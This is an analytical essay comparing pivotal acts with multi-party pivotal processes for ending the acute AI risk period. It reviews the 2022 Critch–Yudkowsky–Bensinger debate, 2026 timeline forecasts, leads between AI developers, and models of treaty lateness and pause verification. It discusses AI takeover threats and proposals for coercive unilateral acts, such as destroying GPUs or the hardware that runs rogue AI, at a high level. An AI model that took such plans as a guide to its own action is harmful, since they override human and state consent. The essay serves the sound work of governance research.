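# Whether slow institutions defeat pivotal processes as much as pivotal acts

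## Pivotal acts, pivotal processes and the time available

In writing about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, a pivotal act is a single large action by one actor that ends the acute risk period. The acute risk period is the time during which someone could build AI that destroys or permanently disempowers humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. A pivotal process aims to end this period through the combined work of several states, companies or other bodies, using treaties, laws or coalitions.

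The stock example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", a phrase the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. GPUs are the chips on which companies train and run AI. The phrase is a deliberately crude placeholder for any action large enough that nobody else could build the dangerous system afterwards. Yudkowsky later explained that he put it bluntly because such actions are frightening and vague language makes them sound less so.

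The term "pivotal process" comes from *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), which illustrates it with an imaginary "AI immune system" consisting of a much more secure internet and devices that shut down any computers apparently running rogue AI. If one institution built this system and imposed it on everyone, that would be a pivotal act. A number of states and companies could reach the same outcome through a pivotal process, with each putting a different part in place.

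Delay alone does not meet either definition. Delaying AI by three years ends the acute risk period only if something else makes the world safe in that time. This matters for processes because much of what governments can do quickly is delay. A quick partial step that slows AI development while a longer process continues is an interim measure, and its value depends on the longer process.

### What each has to go through

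A pivotal act has four stages: the actor must gain the capability, come to trust it, authorise its use and carry out the act. On Yudkowsky's account, the capability has to come from AI, because no person or company knows how to do anything of that size unaided, and an AI powerful enough to do it would not be too weak to be dangerous. To trust the AI, the developer therefore needs good grounds for believing that it will do what it is told and nothing else. Someone with authority, perhaps a chief executive, a board or a head of government, must then give an order that, as Critch points out, would violate other people's property and other states' borders.

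A process has five stages:

- getting on the agenda, when enough governments or companies accept that the problem is theirs to deal with;
- negotiation over who must do what;
- adoption, when states sign the treaty or a legislature passes the law;
- entry into force, the date on which the treaty or law becomes binding, which for a treaty often means waiting for a set number of ratifications;
- implementation, which includes verification, or checking that the parties are keeping to the agreement.

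The institutional lag is the time from recognising a problem to having a measure in force against it. It excludes implementation, so the lag can end before the measure has any effect.

Critics of pivotal acts can object that institutions may act too slowly. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a rival laboratory destroys the world six months after the leader could have done so, and an open-source group does it a year after. The leader must come to trust its system, authorise its use and carry out the act within its lead, which is the time by which it is ahead of the next developer or country. A company with a six-month lead would be too late if it needed seven months to satisfy itself that its system was trustworthy.

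Slow institutions are an obstacle to processes as well as acts, but the two have different start times and deadlines. The critical stages of an act cannot begin until the capability exists, and they must end before a rival catches up. A process can begin at any time, even years before anyone has a dangerous system, and must finish within the window, which is the time left before AI that nobody can control could be built if nothing slows its development. A process may also take longer. If a single board cannot decide in six months, it is hard to see dozens of governments negotiating, signing and ratifying a treaty in twelve. Comparing durations is therefore not enough. The comparison also depends on whether a process can finish within the window more readily than an act can finish within a lead, and whether a process that misses the deadline leaves anything useful behind.

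### The window

Nobody forecasts the window directly. The AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI development, comes closest with its forecasts of two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep the best human team in the world without AI. The second, a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than the top human experts at virtually every task. These milestones matter because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. This could make progress much faster once people are no longer needed for the research.

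In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that they all now expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Individually, they put the probability of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They made these judgements after trying several methods, which gave noticeably different dates.

| Method used by Lifland and colleagues | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
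|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the speed-up they infer for November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much each gain in capability speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
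| Extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is about two months after December 2026, and the latest is about a year and a half after. An automated researcher is not yet an AI that nobody can control, so the window may stay open for some time after one arrives. Lifland and colleagues take little comfort from this, because they think companies are not on track to align such a system, meaning to make its aims match what its developers intend. If they are right, a reasonable estimate for the window is several months to two years.

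It is unclear how far to trust this forecast, because the group's forecasts have moved a long way in one year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an earlier milestone, the full automation of coding, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) found little reason to change anything in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo, the member expecting the fastest progress, then gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole group thought 2027 likely. By November, anyone who had planned a treaty around the August forecasts would have lost a year or more from the schedule, even if negotiators had caused no delay.

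Forecasts that jump to earlier dates like this can jump back, but recent experience mostly favours the faster ones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against what happened over 18 months and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. The comparison covers a single 18-month period and doesn't show whether the next milestones are harder.

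### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The most influential piece of evidence behind the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems and their risks, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR saw no bottleneck that would obviously stop the acceleration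 from continuing over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the reasoning. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project converted the central figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, so they concluded that their model had predicted too little acceleration. But METR's range is so wide that the model may still have been closer to the truth than the measurement, since at the bottom of the range there is hardly any acceleration for AI to have caused.

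A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It adds that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

A direct test of research ability points the other way. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at the research group Epoch AI. AI agents tried to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The experiment used only one technique for comparison, and AI can speed up research a good deal by writing code and running experiments even if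 it can't lead a project. But the result suggests that going from assisting researchers to replacing them, which the 2027 forecasts depend on, is still a large step.

Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own research. In October, the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) stated that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, and that humans remained involved even where AI had taken over some components. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, was crediting recursive self-improvement for Gemini's recent advances in an interview. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, which covered the interview, also reported that AI agents now control part of the computing resources used to develop the next Gemini models. The two statements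 can both be true. Progress may be continuing at its usual pace only because of work done by AI, and practice could also have changed in the weeks between the statements. Still, the October finding came from a formal risk assessment, while the November remark came from an interview with an executive who has commercial reasons to describe a product's success in exciting terms. The finding therefore deserves more weight as a measurement, though the remark is a reason to measure again.

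None of these sources shows that AI can already build its successor without human help. The current disagreement is over whether that is months or several years away, and the answer matters to anyone negotiating a treaty.

### The leads

Public evidence shows that no large American AI company has more than a slight lead over the others. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon appeared at the end of September 2026, it scored 53 on the general capability index described in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous model outside its smaller Flash class had scored 30. A month later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first on Epoch AI's own index, with Google close behind. Neither index converts these gaps into months or covers models that companies keep to themselves, so a company could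 have a larger lead than the scores show, but it would have to guess what its rivals have not released before planning on that lead.

Estimates of the American lead over China are in months. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported in September that Western experts generally put it at around six months. In November, Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and said the United States had about seven times as much computing capacity. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted the China specialist Samm Sacks, who called the gap "narrow and fragile". Individual models have come closer than these estimates suggest. In October, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index, above the best models from OpenAI and Google at the time and behind only Anthropic's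 Claude Opus 5.5, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). One index score is weak evidence that the race is level, particularly given the sevenfold difference in computing capacity.

A lead can also end suddenly through theft. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a Superhuman AI Researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the finished model. Leading American and Chinese companies aren't the only potential rivals, either. Mantell and Stewart report Epoch AI's finding that the best open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, does about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier.

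An actor that wants to act alone has only as much time as its lead over its nearest rival. For an American company, that rival is another American company, and the lead may be zero. A government that could direct all its country's developers might instead have the six-to-nine-month lead over China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that even this is far too short, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Time is therefore severely short for both pivotal acts, which would have a lead of zero to nine months, and pivotal processes, which may have less than two years.

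### Lateness and unwillingness

A process fails through lateness when the parties it needs were willing to agree and to keep the agreement, but ran out of time. It can also fail with time to spare, if a party it needs would have refused however long the talks went on. One way to tell these failures apart is to ask whether the same parties, wanting the same things, would have succeeded with five more years. If so, slowness was to blame.

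Much of the resistance to slowing AI in late 2026 seems to come from unwillingness. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and more time alone would not change that view. Volz and Metz found low expectations of any serious accord between the United States and China, which they attributed to each side seeing the race as decisive and deeply distrusting the other. Faster diplomacy would not remove those obstacles. Pivotal acts can fail in the same way, since an organisation that has the capability and months to use it may decline to do so. In 2022, Critch observed with some relief that none of the successful AI laboratories was set on carrying out a pivotal act, at least not alone.

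In practice, reluctance and slow procedure are hard to separate. A reluctant government seldom refuses outright. It asks for another study or another round of talks, and the resulting delay looks the same as one caused by slow procedure. What people want can also change during the talks if there is an accident or new evidence. Past treaties are the obvious source of data on typical institutional delays, but their dates don't separate stalling from procedure. For example, if one party stalled for eight years of a ten-year negotiation, that negotiation is poor evidence that treaties need ten years.

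## The 2022 dispute over whether collective action can be fast enough

Much of the argument over whether collective action is too slow for AI took place in 2022, in posts and comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people discuss the risks of advanced AI. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, started it with two posts arguing against planning a pivotal act. His main opponents were Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded.

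### Critch's case for processes

Critch's first post dealt with the period when an institution is still preparing for a pivotal act. He imagined one that planned to use AI to shut down every rival project by force, perhaps through hacking, sabotage or threats. It would have to hire people who were comfortable treating the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions would stop working with it, and its own staff would begin to distrust each other. Once the technology existed, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them. Critch added in his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, that fear of such an institution would make its rivals more desperate to "get there first" with acts of their own.

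If he is right, planning an act uses up the time the act needs. Rivals speed up and shorten the lead, and a nervous team spends less of that lead checking its AI. One commenter doubted that the effect was large, because companies already had more than enough reasons to race.

Critch agreed with his opponents that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and that somebody would probably build a lethal system if the world let every project continue. But he denied that the first company to build a safe system must therefore stop the others itself. He argued that the company would probably develop other surprising capabilities long before it had such a system. It could show these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and those outsiders could then help bring in regulation. Critch even favoured developing emergency devices to destroy the hardware running a rogue AI, as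 long as AI companies were not the ones planning to build them.

In his second post, he called a process safer because it can happen "in a piecemeal fashion" without changing the whole world at once. He also thought it would be easier, since no single group would alarm everyone else by preparing to change the world alone. He did not predict that a process would succeed, or say how long one would take or how valuable a half-completed one would be.

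### The force hidden in the example

In the comments, Yudkowsky asked what Critch's imaginary "AI immune system" would involve. He asked whether superhuman AI would have to rewrite the world's software to make it secure, who would operate the shutdown devices and monitor every computer on Earth, and what they would do to a country that refused. He described the operator as a global dictatorship and asked how anyone could be sure that it would stay friendly. The plan would still require force if the work were divided among many institutions, and a vague description made this easy to overlook.

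A commenter who had worked on hardware and software systems thought the electromagnetic pulse devices in Critch's example would probably require explosive warheads, so the network would amount to a set of missiles. The commenter asked whether a network in the United States would fire if it detected a rogue AI in China, and warned that a false alarm could be disastrous.

This objection applies to speed as well as safety. The immune system is a weakest-link problem. Its success depends on the least cooperative country, because a rogue AI could run in any country that stayed out. The builders must either wait for that country to consent or coerce it, which Critch hoped a process would avoid.

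Critch had asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that the immune system would work. Another commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* thought this skipped the hard part. The commenter argued that the general advantages of processes are irrelevant unless somebody can name an outcome that would make the world safe and that a process could plausibly reach. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to time, since nobody can estimate how long an agreement will take without knowing what the parties must agree to.

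Others doubted that governments would act even when the danger was plain. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Despite frightening demonstrations and plenty of regulatory ideas, the world had not banned it. Wentworth thought this was an easier case than AI, since people know what a plague looks like and no giant economic incentive stands in the way. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first. About a year later, Wentworth partly conceded the point because governments had moved marginally closer to stopping work on AI capabilities, although he still saw no ban coming. The lack of a ban on gain-of-function research is better evidence that governments are unwilling than that they are slow, because no deadline cut the effort short.

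Critch answered Yudkowsky by pointing to another of his own posts, *Intergenerational trauma impeding cooperative existential safety efforts*. After talking with about 100 people who had worried about AI before it was fashionable, he concluded that something like inherited trauma was damaging trust between them and newcomers, and was encouraging small groups to take a highly adversarial stance. That might explain why some people give up on mainstream institutions too early, but it doesn't show that those institutions can move quickly.

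### Fifty years or five

Bensinger's objection was the most directly about time. He was happy to consider processes alongside acts, but guessed that something "local, discrete, and act-like" would still be necessary. He argued that every extra step and participant makes a plan harder to check for flaws, and invites design by committee and delays that could doom a promising project. Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, likewise wrote that design by committee "would not exactly go well in practice", judging by how committee-driven institutions work today, though he gave no examples. In a footnote, he ruled out a single global project for all relevant AI work but thought that more modest coordination might well succeed.

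Bensinger distinguished slowing the whole field from slowing one project. He welcomed sane, non-adversarial ways to slow AI progress in general. But he argued that once a careful group is building and aligning its system, any unnecessary delay either makes the group too late or tempts it to cut corners. He compared this with the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the harm that faulty tests could do but led to much greater harm from the lack of testing.

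The comparison fits a rule that slows only careful developers. A rule that slows everybody equally would leave their relative positions unchanged, which would make Bensinger's complaint much weaker. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argued for considering this kind of approach. People who fear that somebody will build a machine that destroys humanity can try to build a safe and equally powerful one first, but they can also try to stop anyone from building such machines, at least while it remains unclear how dangerous they are.

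In October 2022, Bensinger put numbers on the dispute in the comments on *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*. He wrote that most hopes for governance seemed to need something like fifty years between the arrival of human-level AI and the point when anyone could destroy the world with it. During that time, people would see many human-level disasters, governments would respond badly and then correct themselves, and researchers and policymakers would agree on a plan. He thought one year, or perhaps five, was more realistic.

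Bensinger reasoned from the board game Go. Less than a year passed between the time when no AI could beat a human professional in a standard game and the time when no human could beat the best AI. He expected a similarly short gap between AI first matching top human scientists and no human scientist being able to match the best AI. Go is only one case, and Go players, unlike scientists, don't have to wait for laboratory results. The fifty years were also his impression of what other people were hoping for, not a figure he derived from any particular proposal.

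Haydn Belfield, who then researched extreme risks at the University of Cambridge, called fifty years a bit pessimistic. He cited the nuclear and biological weapons agreements of 1972 and the US–Russian New START treaty, which took about two years. He argued that two states can generally agree on arms control with monitoring and verification in less than five years.

Bensinger and Belfield were timing different things. Bensinger counted from the point when AI reaches the level of the best scientists, but treaty negotiations can start years before that. Belfield's "less than five years" covers only the talks, which are one part of the institutional lag. By his own dating, thinkers had largely worked out the ideas behind nuclear deterrence by around 1960, twelve years before the 1972 agreement. He also compared the position of AI in October 2022 with that of nuclear weapons in early 1962, before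 the Cuban missile crisis and the hotline. Taken literally, the comparison puts the first major AI treaty in about 2032. Belfield thought the equivalent steps might take years or decades. He didn't offer a forecast, and claimed only that it was too early to call the project infeasible.

Belfield was more persuasive on who has to agree first. Bensinger had asked what would stop individuals from eventually training a world-destroying AI on a home computer. Belfield replied that major states would have this ability first, then smaller states and large companies, and only later small groups and individuals. The major states could therefore agree among themselves, then make non-proliferation agreements, and then regulate and monitor companies and individuals. The first step would need only a few governments, and the later steps would have later deadlines.

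But those deadlines may be close together, because the best open-weight models in 2026 were only months behind the best closed ones on cybersecurity. As Bensinger pointed out in 2022, governments weren't leading AI research, so they would have to control their own companies before they could promise each other anything.

### A treaty before deployment

Belfield imagined a state with convincing evidence that a rival would probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The state could accept this, threaten the rival, or negotiate an agreement before deployment. He considered negotiation the least bad choice.

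The treaty would forbid the rival from deploying its system until it could prove the system was aligned. It would also specify the system's purpose, since a government might fear an obedient AI serving a hostile state as much as a disobedient one. Inspectors could track chips, data centres and the work of AI specialists. Two states might even install locks on computing hardware so that neither could use it for certain purposes without the other's permission. Belfield was unsure whether any of this would reassure a suspicious government, and called for much more research.

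With two years' warning, a negotiation as quick as New START would just fit, but one that took four years would be too late, even though it would meet Belfield's standard of less than five. States could draft terms and develop inspection methods in advance. Belfield also observed that sanctions and sabotage usually delay a determined country without stopping it. Such a delay could give negotiators more time, at the risk of causing the conflict that the treaty was meant to avoid.

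### Whether small changes add up

Jan Kulveit, who studies AI alignment and complex systems, thought the idea of a pivotal act pushed people towards sudden, powerful interventions and discouraged them from looking for small shifts that might together change where things were heading. It excluded, for example, a programme with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. Elsewhere, he compared the problem with nuclear power. A police team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but most of a power plant's safety comes from many layers of protection that keep one failure from causing another.

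The exclusion is deliberate, and *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes the reason for it. When a project turns out to matter less than its supporters thought, they are tempted to defend it as an input to "a large pool of goodness" that has many other inputs. Under a strict definition, they have to explain how the danger would end.

If Kulveit's programme is cumulative, meaning that each completed part reduces risk by itself, it leaves the world safer even if it runs out of time. But even if a fifth of all developers became careful each year, the programme would need five years to reach them all, and after two years 60% would be as careless as ever. Those two years would reduce the risk meaningfully if each careless developer adds a little to it, but very little if any one of them is almost certain to cause the catastrophe.

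Bensinger replied that he had never wanted people to stop discussing processes. He objected to making pivotal acts a taboo subject, because humanity would then be unprepared if it turned out to need one. He considered complexity a drawback to weigh against other drawbacks. He also didn't think people could judge whether gradual change would be enough from how common it is. He compared a pivotal act to the key for a particular lock. If only that key opens the door, it doesn't matter how rarely people use keys of its kind.

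Kulveit put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2% to 5%. Bensinger gave the same range for the chance that, if the future is saved, a pivotal process will have saved it. Kulveit attributed the disagreement to different starting assumptions about whether the abilities of intelligent systems change smoothly or in jumps. Bensinger denied having any general belief in jumps and said he was reasoning from what general intelligence is and from how inventions begin to work. Neither percentage came from a count of past cases, so the matching ranges show little beyond how far apart the two men were.

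### When a process has to finish

Another argument in the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* implies that a process has less time to succeed. One commenter argued that once a company has built and aligned a very powerful AI, it no longer matters much whether the company used to favour acts or processes, because it will ask the AI what to do and the AI will recommend a unilateral act or shared action, whichever is better. A second commenter objected that a process might prevent anyone from building such a system until alignment was solved. The first accepted this, but said that Critch's claim should then be that humanity can complete a process before an AI-assisted act becomes possible.

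If the leader's new power to act alone changes the situation as soon as it arrives, a process does not gain the extra months that rivals take to catch up. The window already excludes those months.

The commenter thought that a huge technical project to solve alignment had a much better chance than a process completed on this schedule. But the argument assumes an AI that gives wise and honest advice and a company that follows it. If the developers can't trust their system, no safe act is possible yet, and other governments can still negotiate. Even a trustworthy system might recommend completing a half-finished treaty, which would be easier than starting a new one. A process that missed the earlier deadline would therefore lose its control over what the leading developer does, but the work already done on it might still be useful.

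### What has to follow an act

Institutions may also be too slow after a successful act. A commenter on Critch's first post predicted that if a company destroyed the world's AI chips, every government would treat it as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their chip factories in a more hostile world. Wentworth answered that destroying the chips would count as a pivotal act only if something also prevented people from making new ones. That follows from the definition, but it makes the job much bigger, because the company would have to hold off the world's governments or leave behind something that kept working without it. Wentworth mentioned chip-destroying nanomachines that are very hard to eradicate, but said this was not meant as a realistic proposal.

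Barten (2023) took this further in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, arguing that an aligned AI might have to keep destroying dangerous hardware forever. If nobody carries out a pivotal act, a safe AI in careful hands would not stop careless people from building an unsafe one, so Barten concluded that the world needs lasting regulation in any case. Barten guessed that governments were more likely to coordinate on adequate regulation than developers were to align a superintelligence in time and use it for a successful act.

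Soares also expected institutions to have a role after the act. He thought a developer that had ended the immediate danger should hand decisions about the long-term future to "some healthy process" and not impose its own values. He was fairly optimistic about this stage because humanity could take its time once nobody was about to destroy the world. But humanity would have that time only if the act's effects lasted as long as the institutions needed. If states could rebuild their chip factories in five years, they would have five years to agree on controls, and diplomacy could take longer than that.

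A commenter on Barten's post suggested that a permanent ban might be unnecessary, because an aligned AI that could do research and run industry might build up so many resources that no later AI could threaten it. Barten doubted that the public would let any AI become so powerful. Another commenter worried that a regulatory body able to prevent unauthorised AI for centuries would have to be more stable than any state so far, and might abuse its power. Both concerns apply whether the lasting protection starts with an act or with a treaty.

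### The argument in premises

None of the three at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out the case in this form, but their objections combine into an argument with six premises:

1. The acute risk period will not end unless somebody deliberately ends it.
2. Soon after one developer can build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, careless developers will be able to do the same.
3. A process that ends the acute risk period needs so many parties and steps that it will not finish in time.
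4. An unfinished process gives little protection.
5. A careful developer can build the AI it needs for an act, come to trust it and use it before a careless developer catches up.
6. The act's protection lasts until something permanent replaces it.

The conclusion is that a pivotal act offers a better chance than a pivotal process. The premises are mostly empirical, but they differ in how much evidence anyone could collect before the event. The fourth premise also depends on how people design an agreement, because they can build it from parts that are useful on their own.

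Events since 2022 support the idea that rivals follow closely, with leads of zero to nine months by late 2026. This weakens the case for a slow treaty, but it weakens the case that one developer can act in time at least as much. Soares thought that by far the most likely outcome was that developers would fail to align their AI and destroy everyone. Even if processes are probably too slow, the conclusion holds only if an act is more likely to succeed, and nobody in the exchange gave a timetable for an act.

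The history of treaties and regulation provides evidence about whether pivotal processes take too long and whether unfinished ones are useless. There is less evidence about how long a pivotal act's protection would last, because nobody has carried one out. The nearest precedent is the four years in which only the United States had nuclear weapons.

More recent writing also challenges the assumption that a process needs many parties from the start. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks what makes it so hard to agree not to build more dangerous AI. Grace grants that the average person faces obstacles, but points out that four of the people apparently giving in to the arms race themselves say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. An agreement among so few people would not bind China or later entrants, so it could only be an interim measure. But it would need no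 ratification, so slow institutions would be a poor excuse for failing to reach it.

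## What lateness costs an act and a process

The argument that processes are too slow relies on the premise that an unfinished process gives little protection. A small model shows how much changes if that premise is false. The model is only an illustration, because its inputs are round numbers and its six-year horizon is much longer than the several months to two years that forecasts from late 2026 suggest.

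### Three measures and a deadline

Suppose the window for preventing disaster closes at an unknown time T, which is equally likely to fall at any point in the next six years. An all-or-nothing measure prevents disaster if it is complete before T and otherwise does nothing. If it takes d years, its chance of success is P(T > d) = (6 − d)/6. A pivotal act is all-or-nothing, so one that takes two years has a 4/6 chance. A process can also be all-or-nothing, for example if a treaty has no effect until the last necessary country joins. If that takes five years, the treaty has a 1/6 chance.

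Suppose a cumulative process also takes five years, advances evenly, and averts disaster with probability equal to the share completed when the window closes. There is a 5/6 chance that the window closes during the first five years, in which case the process is half complete on average, and a 1/6 chance that it closes in the sixth year, after the process is complete. The overall chance of averting disaster is (5/6 × 1/2) + (1/6 × 1), or 7/12.

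| Measure | On schedule | One year later | On schedule, with an interim measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act, 2 years | 4/6 (67%) | 3/6 (50%) | 5/6 (83%) |
| All-or-nothing process, 5 years | 1/6 (17%) | 0 | 1/3 (33%) |
| Cumulative process, 5 years | 7/12 (58%) | 1/2 (50%) | 7/10 (70%) |

With one more year of delay, the act and the all-or-nothing process each lose 1/6, which leaves the all-or-nothing process with nothing. The cumulative process loses only 1/12. It also does nearly as well as an act that is ready three years sooner. The incremental reply to the charge of slowness is that a process that runs out of time may still have removed much of the danger.

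The reply looks even better if the window is short. If T falls within the next two years, the two-year act and the five-year all-or-nothing process have no chance, while the cumulative process has only a 1/5 chance.

But the parts have to take effect early. If negotiators spend three years reaching an agreement and its rules then come in evenly over the next two, the process still takes five years, but its chance falls from 7/12 to 1/3. A process that brings all its parts into force on the last day is back at 1/6, however many there are. So how long institutions take to deliver the first useful part matters, as well as when they deliver the last.

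### Buying a year

The last column of the table adds an interim measure that takes one year to put in place and then postpones T by a year if T has not already come. The five-year all-or-nothing process now succeeds if the window would otherwise have closed after year four, which doubles its chance from 1/6 to 1/3. The act now succeeds if the window would otherwise have closed after year one, so its chance rises from 4/6 to 5/6.

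The act's gain depends on the measure slowing everyone except the actor. If the act needs powerful AI, and the measure slows all AI research by a year, the act will probably be ready a year later too, and its chance returns to 4/6. Diplomats don't need better AI to negotiate a treaty, so a general slowdown helps a process more reliably than it helps an act. A year is also a generous assumption, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay Anthropic announced in November 2026 would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

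On the model's assumptions, the interim measure could arrive as late as year four and still double the chance of the all-or-nothing process. A more detailed model by the economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives reason to doubt this. It covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it surpasses top human experts. During this period, both using existing systems and building stronger ones are dangerous. A pause removes the danger from building while it lasts, but the danger from use continues, so pausing is worthwhile only if safety researchers learn enough in the meantime.

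Gan adds up the monthly danger over the whole period to get a total of 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A month's pause at the start removes about 0.12 of that total. Later pauses help less, and after about month 16 a pause increases the danger, because the existing systems are already dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer. Moving the freed computing power into safety research roughly doubles the initial benefit, but delays the point at which pausing becomes harmful by less than a month.

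Waiting can be better under some assumptions. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then, the best time to begin a year-long pause is month nine. Even then, waiting cuts the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 without waiting. The 75% and the 18 months are judgements by the AI Futures Project, so the exact months mean little. The reason for the decline is more general, and it suggests that a late interim measure can do much less good than an early one, or even do harm.

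The measures that are quickest to prepare may also be the crudest. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists several ways for the US government to slow its own developers. Its best guess at the ideal is a limit on each company's risk, enforced by independent assessors, but it says this needs more preparation time than the alternatives. If the benefit of delay shrinks as quickly as Gan's model suggests, a cruder rule that is ready sooner could be better, at least until the assessors are ready.

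Keeping a pause going is a separate problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two rival countries to stop advancing AI while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. Because of that growth, a country that secretly resumes work needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. As the pause goes on, the other country has less time to respond, so deterring cheating requires more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of them.

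In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to about 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement is never worthwhile. On these numbers, a pause could give negotiators an extra year, but it could not hold for the four years a slow treaty might still need.

### One participant, some or all

The simple model treats a process as a single job, but its value also depends on who takes part. Economists study this through public goods, which are benefits that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways in which individual contributions can combine:

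- With summed effort, the total counts. It doesn't matter which country cuts its greenhouse gas emissions, only how much all countries cut together.
- With a weakest link, the smallest contribution counts. A ring of dikes protects an island only as well as the weakest dike does.
- With a single best effort, which Hirshleifer called "best-shot", the largest contribution counts. Once one country has invented a vaccine, others can use it.

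Scott Barrett, who studies international cooperation, applied these types to relations between states in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Barrett also separated goods that countries can supply bit by bit from goods that they supply either completely or not at all. This distinction resembles the one between cumulative and all-or-nothing measures, and it doesn't always match the three types.

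Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem, because one infected country could have spread the disease back to all the others. A country that eliminated smallpox at home saved lives immediately, but it couldn't safely stop vaccinating until the last country had eliminated it too. Barrett reports that about $100 million in international aid helped to produce gains worth about $1.35 billion a year, and that the campaign still nearly failed. If it had stopped halfway, many countries would have been better off, but they would have had to keep vaccinating.

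A pivotal act is a single-best-effort good. Barrett gives a condition for when one country will supply such a good alone. Let B₁ be the benefit to the country that gains most, and C the cost. If B₁ is greater than C, that country has reason to go ahead whatever the others do. If only the combined benefits of all countries exceed C, they need to coordinate. A government that expects an uncontrolled AI to kill its whole population would easily meet the first condition if it believed its act would work.

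Hirshleifer's theory predicts that people will supply too little of a single-best-effort good, because each can wait for somebody else to make the effort. Free riding should be mildest for a weakest-link good, since anyone who shirks spoils the result for themselves too. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the predicted pattern.

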